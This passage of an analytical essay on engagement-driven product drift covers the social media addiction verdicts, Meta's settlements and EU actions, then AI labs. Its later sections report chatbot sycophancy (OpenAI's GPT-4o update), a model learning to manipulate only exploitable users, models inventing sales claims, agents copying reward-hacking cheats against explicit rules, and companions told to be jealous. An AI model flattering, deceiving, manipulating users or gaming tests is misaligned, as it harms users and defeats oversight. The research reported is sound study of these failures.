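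Much of the defence concerned causes rather than intent. Meta and Google pointed to K.G.M.'s early childhood, including alleged abuse by her mother and her father's departure when she was 3. They also argued that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction, according to the Daily Journal. YouTube's lawyer said that "infinite scroll is not infinite" and had lasted as little as 74 seconds in her case, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. These are serious arguments because many things can damage a teenager's mental health, but the jurors only had to find that the apps were a substantial factor, not the sole or main one.

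In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she rejected their Section 230 argument because the law doesn't address their design choices and because the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube had also appealed by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

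Two later Los Angeles trials, planned for August and November, never took place. The companies settled, except for Meta in the August case, where the plaintiff dropped the remaining claims against it without a settlement. Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, points out that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Settling early also leaves open what those executives knew.

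### The New Mexico verdict

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found against Meta in a case that New Mexico had brought in December 2023. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for teenagers. It also alleged that Meta had designed the apps in ways that encouraged compulsive use and exposed children to sexual predators.

The case depended on the state's Unfair Practices Act, under which a deceptive practice includes a false or misleading statement "knowingly made" (Justia, *2024 New Mexico Statutes*, 2024). A civil penalty, which can't exceed $5,000 per violation, also requires that the company acted "willfully" (Justia, *2019 New Mexico Statutes*, 2019).

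The jury found willful violations on two counts, one for unfair or deceptive practices and one for "unconscionable" practices. The second meant taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, PBS reports. The jury counted 37,500 violations on each count and applied the maximum penalty to all 75,000, for a total of $375 million (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). The state had wanted more than $2 billion, based on one violation per count for each of an average of 208,700 teenage users, but the jury counted less than a fifth of that number of violations.

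Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told jurors that the state had to prove Meta "intentionally lied about its intentions". He argued that it couldn't, given how often Meta had put safety ahead of growth. Meta also said it discloses the risks and would appeal. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million more, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

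### What the jurors had to believe

Neither jury had to find that anyone wanted to hurt children. Negligence doesn't even require knowledge. Jurors who answered yes to "know or should it reasonably have known" may have believed that YouTube foresaw the danger or that it failed to look, and the form doesn't show which.

The finding on malice, oppression or fraud goes further. California's Civil Code defines malice as either an intention to injure or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Judge Kuhl upheld the punitive damages against Meta on the second ground, describing a "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users", as quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents K.G.M. If the verdict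 is right, Meta consciously disregarded the risk, which rules out pure drift but doesn't establish that Meta aimed to cause harm.

New Mexico's supreme court held in *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus* (1991) that a statement counts as knowingly misleading if the person making it should have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence, so "knowingly" can cover a failure to investigate. The finding of willfulness makes innocent ignorance less likely. But someone can deceive parents about a danger without wanting their children to be harmed.

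Both verdicts also treat each company as if it had one mind. On the Los Angeles forms, jurors answered questions about what Meta and YouTube knew or should have known, not which employees knew it or when, so the answers can't show when drift ended.

One advantage of the "should have known" standard is that it gives companies a reason to study their users. If courts punished only actual knowledge, a company would be safest doing no research. Meta told the Los Angeles jury that its internal research was meant to help make its apps safer. Critics have used such research as evidence against Meta, so other companies may be tempted to stop doing it. Liability for failing to investigate makes stopping less attractive, though punitive damages still fall mainly on companies whose leaders knew about the harm.

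### When drift becomes a choice

Keeping a harmful feature becomes a choice once someone with the power to remove it has credible evidence of the harm and has had time to act. Time matters because even a willing executive needs to check the evidence and find a fix.

Meta's handling of scam ads changed in stages. In 2022 the company mostly failed to look for them. By 2023 its safety staff knew how many valid user reports it was mishandling and aimed to fix only part of the problem, so some managers foresaw the harm. If the November 2024 document comparing scam revenue with likely fines is accurate, leaders with the power to act had also accepted the harm. They still didn't intend the fraud, because the same money from honest advertisers would have suited Meta at least as well.

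Loot boxes are a less settled case. The public research gives studios a reason to wonder about their heavy spenders, but a studio can't learn who its own customers are from surveys of gamers in general. It could find out fairly cheaply by sending a standard gambling questionnaire to a random sample of its heavy spenders. If they are 0.5 percent of players, as in the puzzle game, a game with a million players has 5,000 of them. A studio that has never thought of doing this is failing to look. One that decides against the survey because it fears the answer is ignoring the risk, and one that gets a bad answer and keeps the design is doing so knowingly.

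### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who had no part in the decision, and blaming the whole organization holds no individual responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

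Drift makes both tests hard to apply. When the harm comes from hundreds of tiny changes, removing any one engineer would leave the total almost unchanged. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that tiny contributions can still be wrong. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes no victim's pain noticeably worse, although together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. Unlike the torturers, most of the photo app's engineers don't know what the others are doing, so Thompson's excuse of ignorance covers them.

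It applies less well to the people who designed the incentives. Thompson later argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that people should be held responsible for how they design an organization. The photo app's leaders chose daily users as the main metric, set the quarterly target and put nobody in charge of the combined effect on users. They may never have heard of the hidden switch, but they were at least negligent, because they could have foreseen that a hard target would produce something like it if nobody watched the side effects.

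Those leaders could answer that they were under pressure too, from investors and rivals, and that every metric is imperfect. YouTube's managers chose watch time in an honest attempt to find a better proxy, and it would be unfair to blame them for every later effect. It is fairer to ask whether they kept checking that the metric still served viewers, and whether anyone who found that it didn't had the power to change it.

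Even if the designers are to blame, some of the people below them may be too. The notifications team may not have set the target, but it deliberately hid the switch from users.

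## What has reduced the drift where it was tried?

A remedy reduces drift only if it changes what a company launches and leaders keep paying for it through bad quarters. Measurement is the easiest remedy to justify inside a company because it sometimes shows that annoying users loses money, as Google's ads blindness study did.

### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

In a Facebook experiment, people who got only a few notifications were more satisfied but used the app less. The company's data scientists suspected that satisfied users would eventually return more often, so they kept the experiment running for a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use slowly recovered, and after a year the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

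A team relying on a two-week test would have rejected the change. Even a team that knew the one-year result might struggle to launch it. Suppose sending fewer notifications lowers the photo app's use to 3 percent below normal in the first quarter and 1.5 percent below in the second. Use returns to normal in the third quarter and stays 1 percent above normal from the fourth. The gains don't make up for the early losses until the eighth quarter, and by then the team has probably missed at least two targets.

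Instagram has since cut notifications too. It first stopped sending daily digests when a model predicted that the user wouldn't click. The click rate rose, but Meta (2022) found that many of the remaining digests went to very active users, who often would have seen the same stories anyway, and its engineers saw a chance to send those users fewer. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that also reduced notification volume and raised engagement rates.

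So Meta has kept looking for ways to send fewer notifications, but these cases don't show what it would do if sending fewer made users happier and permanently reduced use. The 2025 post still describes notifications as "one of the most powerful tools for bringing people back".

### What long holdouts can find

Facebook also ran a long holdout experiment on its feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a random group of users whose ranking formula left out some quality terms, such as the one for clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active. A team judged on the first month's results would have had reason to remove the quality terms from everyone's feed.

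Long holdouts can also provide evidence against a suspected harm. In the nine-year experiment that Collis describes, a random group of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. A study of 53,083 people found no significant difference between users with and without ads in how much they valued Facebook. This is good evidence that ordinary ads do little harm to the average user, though we can learn almost nothing from it about the few who lose their savings to a scam.

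Withholding a protection from a control group is riskier than withholding a new notification. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who viewed a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He died by suicide in February 2022, and nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him.

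A holdout rarely needs to be that large. On a platform with 100 million users, a 1 percent holdout contains a million people, enough to measure average use with a standard error of about 0.1 percent. Measuring rare harms takes larger groups, but a company can end the holdout as soon as it is clear that the protection works.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can ask users about individual posts instead of waiting years to see whether they come back. It shows a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to each post's ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used such surveys.

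The predictions are only weakly correlated with people's real answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2, which means its model explains about 4 percent of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a feed, because it chooses from many posts. If it shows the tenth of posts with the highest predicted answers, and both predictions and answers follow bell curves, the real answers will average about 0.35 standard deviations higher than for posts chosen at random. A weak correlation can do harm over many launches for the same reason.

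In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In a 2022 analysis, adding small signs of dislike to the ranking, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent and raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3 percent.

It is less clear how much survey-based ranking costs platforms. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. If it is true, better retention could make up for the cost. Otherwise, platforms will be under pressure to rely less on surveys whenever engagement falls.

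A company also chooses which question to ask. "Worth your time" sets a low bar, and participants said that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. It could also look for the wording that reduces engagement the least.

Questions about single posts don't measure whether a platform improves people's lives, and broader surveys have mostly detected no effect. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about its switch to meaningful social interactions and found that general well-being was no different in a group held out of the change for six months. An internal document called such sentiment measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

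One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". Reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers is feasible, whereas raising teenagers' general well-being is very hard. Companies can also look beyond the average user. YouTube's researchers described a change to its recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it.

### Teams, targets and defaults

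Someone still has to act on the measurements. One proposal is to give a safety team the power to block a launch, but there is little public evidence on how such vetoes work in consumer technology firms. More evidence exists on what happens to teams whose work costs the company money. For instance, after Meta disbanded its team fighting scam ads from China, most of the team's progress disappeared.

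Frances Haugen told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that Facebook had dissolved her Civic Integrity team soon after the 2020 US election. Facebook replied that it had moved the team's work into a larger group. Either way, the team couldn't protect itself from a reorganization. A team's veto over launches would have the same weakness if the executives who wanted a launch could also close the team.

Paired targets make the growth team partly responsible for quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe team goals that run for 6 to 12 months and compare the quality and use of the product between users who received the team's changes and a holdout group. This comparison can catch the combined effect of many launches, which ordinary guardrails miss. It may still end too early, since Facebook's holdout group without quality terms looked better after one month and worse only after two years.

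A paired target also needs a rule for when its two measures conflict. If daily users rise by 1 percent and quality falls by 1 percent, someone has to decide whether the team succeeded. Meta described such a rule to the Senate, but outsiders can't check whether its managers follow it.

Changing a default has a much larger effect than offering a setting. According to a 2021 Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72 percent of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on themselves, while 35 percent left it on when it was the default.

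The other 65 percent turned the counts back on, which supports Instagram's claim that many people found hiding them annoying. It is also a good argument for hiding them by default, because people who disliked the default could evidently find the switch, while almost nobody used the optional version. But a company can reverse a default in a single launch, and can do so after a bad quarter unless someone outside the company prevents it.

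### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days into the Oakland trial, Meta settled with most US states without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that the deal makes its limits on teen social media use legally binding instead of leaving them to company policy.

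Users under 18 will get time limits by default, and only a parent can lift them. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban cosmetic-surgery filters and block notifications at night and during school hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Some terms get stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar ones:

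| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's total payment | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Under the clause, Meta would pay about $5 billion more if its rivals face the same rules. As with the two photo apps, a rule that also binds competitors could be worth paying for. The clause also gives the states a financial reason to pursue the other companies.

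Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the full payment is only about three months of Meta's profit, and that Meta has ten years to pay it. The product changes may therefore matter more than the money.

They have large gaps, because they leave infinite scroll in place and teenagers must choose the non-personalized feed themselves. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson this was a "major missed opportunity". Research on Twitter found that only 1 to 10 percent of users opted out of its algorithmic feed. Rosenblat also doubted that a chronological feed was the best alternative, which fits the mixed results of the feed experiments.

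The changes apply only in the United States. Most terms last ten years, but CyberInsider reports the daily limit and night block initially last only five. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified at the trial, objected that the deal "allows Meta to define harm" and does little about what teenagers see during their two hours (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*).

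Parents can easily check whether Instagram closes at midnight. For less visible changes, the deal gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must correct any "material weakness" the auditor finds, but can reject its other recommendations. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public probably won't see the data.

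No results yet show whether the changes help teenagers. Meta has a year just to build the system that must tell children, teenagers and adults apart. A new research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it, who may differ from those who refuse.

### New Mexico's order

The New Mexico judge's order requires less redesign than the settlement, which came three weeks later. The state had wanted fundamental changes to addictive features, but most of the measures reported in AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) concern informing users and determining their ages. Meta must regularly show users screens about its safety tools, keep improving its age estimates, and try to build a model within two years that identifies children under 13. Of the $567 million, $420 million will pay for treatment for young people.

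The judge refused to order age verification for children under 13, partly because federal privacy law prevented it. He also thought it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to require age checks from Meta but not its competitors. Courts that hear cases against one company at a time will keep facing this problem.

Meta must report on its progress twice a year, and the state can review its information screens, but the company has said it will appeal. The order and the jury's earlier $375 million penalty would together cost less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, so Meta has little financial reason to change a profitable design.

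### Europe's duty to look for harm

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess how their design could harm users and to reduce the risks they find. A company can therefore break the law by failing to look for risks. In February 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok's screen-time tools seemed ineffective because users could easily dismiss them.

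The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article calls the legal basis contestable.

In November the Commission challenged TikTok's ranking itself. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control.

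Explicit preferences may be harder to use than the Commission suggests. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the ranking controls, and the Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok would probably need surveys and a model to predict how people who never use the controls would answer them.

The Commission has better access than most outsiders. It obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin reports that officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them. Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library in Japan suggests they are right to worry, but the secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to check the Commission's work.

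None of these findings on addictive design is final, so it is too early to say whether they will change the products. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual global revenue, which for Meta would be more than $10 billion. In December 2025, the Commission closed the advertising transparency part of its TikTok investigation with binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May.

In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A platform might satisfy that wording by adding one survey question to its formula with a tiny weight.

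## Have AI labs drifted in the same way?

AI labs also have to decide how much weight to give each signal when they train a chatbot. Those weights shape how the chatbot talks to people, much as a feed's ranking formula determines which posts they see. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training, which led to a flattering ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days.

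### How approval entered the training

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one new model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and software scores them on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. High scores make similar answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

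An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the approval signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average:

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
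| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The weight starts at 20 percent, and two teams each propose a change that would add 10 points. Each team tests its change alone, sees that honesty still wins and reports no problem. With both changes the weight is 40 percent, and flattery wins. In the drift model, the harms of separate changes added up, but here neither change does any harm until someone combines them.

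Someone at the photo app had to think of hiding the off switch, but OpenAI's model could learn to flatter users without anyone suggesting it. When users' approval is part of the training, a model can pick up any habit they reward, including ones no designer would have proposed. These habits are also harder for reviewers to catch, because they can read a description of a hidden switch but have to discover a new model's habits by talking to it. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

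### The launch

OpenAI came to judge ChatGPT partly by how often people used it. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told them that hiring a company to measure its audience in early 2023 was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

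That month engineers narrowed many candidate models to a handful and A/B tested those. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI launched HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some had said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague one.

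None of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy, so it had no number to weigh against the A/B results. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Yet OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Once HH was public, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records the reaction to a single answer, so it can miss that someone who enjoys a compliment once may be annoyed by the fiftieth. Or perhaps most users still liked HH and only the vocal ones objected, which would be more worrying because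 a failure that drew fewer complaints might have stayed in place.

OpenAI decided within three days to go back to the previous version, GG, from late March. GG was sycophantic too, and chief executive Sam Altman said the "last couple of" updates had that fault, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test that compares a new model with the current one can't detect flattery that both share, so each launch can make a slightly more flattering model the baseline for the next test.

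The company also promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It won't have to give anything up to keep that promise until a popular model fails the check.

### Warnings before the launch

Researchers had described the mechanism well before 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the human judgments that labs use for training and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had, and he asked colleagues to investigate. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

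In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe OpenAI as torn between research and mass popularity. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. People involved in the training called the use of these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The reporters say engineers kept relying on such signals even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

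OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the launch, but it also ignored people who saw the danger. So drift explains how flattery got into the model better than it explains the decision to launch HH.

### Leaderboards

Outside evaluations can correct a company's view of its own product, but only if they measure something different. LM Arena is a public website where people put the same question to two models and choose the better answer. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. An anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, and GPT-4o reached the top of the leaderboard in May 2024.

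OpenAI's internal "win rate" came from similar comparisons. The training signal, the internal metric and the public leaderboard therefore all rewarded the answer that people liked best when they read it. The same bias could raise scores on all three, so their agreement was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

People also prefer answers for good reasons, such as clarity, so a high rank isn't evidence of flattery. A high rank becomes a problem when a lab trains a model to achieve it. One person who worked on the model said that after teaching a model to copy users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

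### The safer model and the "Code Orange"

After the rollback, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged their delusions. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

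The Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

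Many users called GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Turley declared another Code Orange, this time about growth. He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goal, according to an attached memo, was to increase daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

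OpenAI was still working on safety. That same month it reported a 65 percent cut in the rate of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines. But the growth target gave staff a reason to revisit what had made the old model popular. In December Altman declared a "code red", told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should top LM Arena. Training on those signals had raised daily use by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" amount.

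By then OpenAI's leaders knew the harm that giving too much weight to user approval could do. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review. Going back to user signals was therefore a deliberate bet that the safeguards would hold. The move didn't relieve the pressure quickly, as ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

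### Do people really prefer flattery?

Several studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models told 51 percent of these posters that they weren't at fault.

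Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those who got the flattering chatbot became 25 percent more convinced they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have been avoiding condemnation rather than seeking praise, and a tactful, honest chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one. The experiment also measured only what people intended to do.

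Evidence from real use points the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

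Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings given during the conversation can't reflect this regret. They also come only from people who chose to give them, and some of those people may sincerely want to defer to a chatbot. Still, even a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

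Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, only 2 percent of whom would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognize those users from context and gave harmful answers only to them. Unlike a studio testing loot boxes, which sells the same boxes to everyone, a chatbot can behave differently with each person. An A/B test on such a model would show higher approval from the 2 percent and no change among the rest, which would look like an improvement.

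Flattery does the company some harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed it, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Thumbs-up counts would leave them out, because people who have stopped chatting no longer rate the answers.

### Training models to win customers

Competition can push a model toward dishonesty in the same indirect way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty people simulated by another language model chose between them, and the majority's favourite became a training example. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people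 thought of each version.

El and Zou then let the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new material and counted harmful outputs. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Wins above 50% | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
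| Llama, elections | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, the product description for a watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch, but the model trained with text feedback praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material". Nobody had asked the model to invent details, but specific claims can help sell a product, and the simulated customers couldn't check them.

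The relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 percent, or about four more pitches in a thousand. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The simpler method, which gave Llama the 6.3-point gain, raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

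Llama's false claims on social media fell by 29 percent while its posts became more popular. When El and Zou used a different simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In the drift model, r was positive in most of these cases but negative in some.

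The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch 56 percent of the time, close to the simulated result. But real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, so training on real feedback might produce less deception, as El and Zou acknowledge.

### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws, can also spread between models without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this behavior. AI agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

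Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Later experiments varied what agents saw in the shared record:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
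|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The pattern resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where each safe return became a precedent for accepting more damage. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the rule doesn't really apply. A cheat also gives them working code, which could explain why many copied even one that was rejected. Vaid found evidence for both explanations, since the same code spread much further when it was labeled "accepted".

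The timing of warnings mattered too. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating on the first problem reached 30 percent after three rounds without warnings and 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

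Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them used problems that an honest agent couldn't pass, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat at work. The habit was also less durable than the headline figures suggest. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of companies may depend on the setting.

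The results matter for companies that let agents run product experiments and learn from a shared log. If a change is logged as a success because it raised clicks, other agents may imitate it whether or not it helped users. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a product team, that could mean checking a change against a measure the agents weren't trying to raise before logging it as a success.

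### Companions designed to hold attention

Some AI companies instruct their chatbots to keep people talking. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the Washington Post, reports that Musk repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds" at his AI company, xAI, according to two people familiar with the meetings. The metric measures how long people spend talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

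In 2025 xAI released Ani, a sexualized anime-style companion. Its instructions, which the Post obtained, were to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions were to create a connection that would leave people "wanting more right now". Whoever wrote these lines chose to keep users through emotional pressure, so drift explains little here. xAI and Musk didn't respond to the Post's detailed request for comment.

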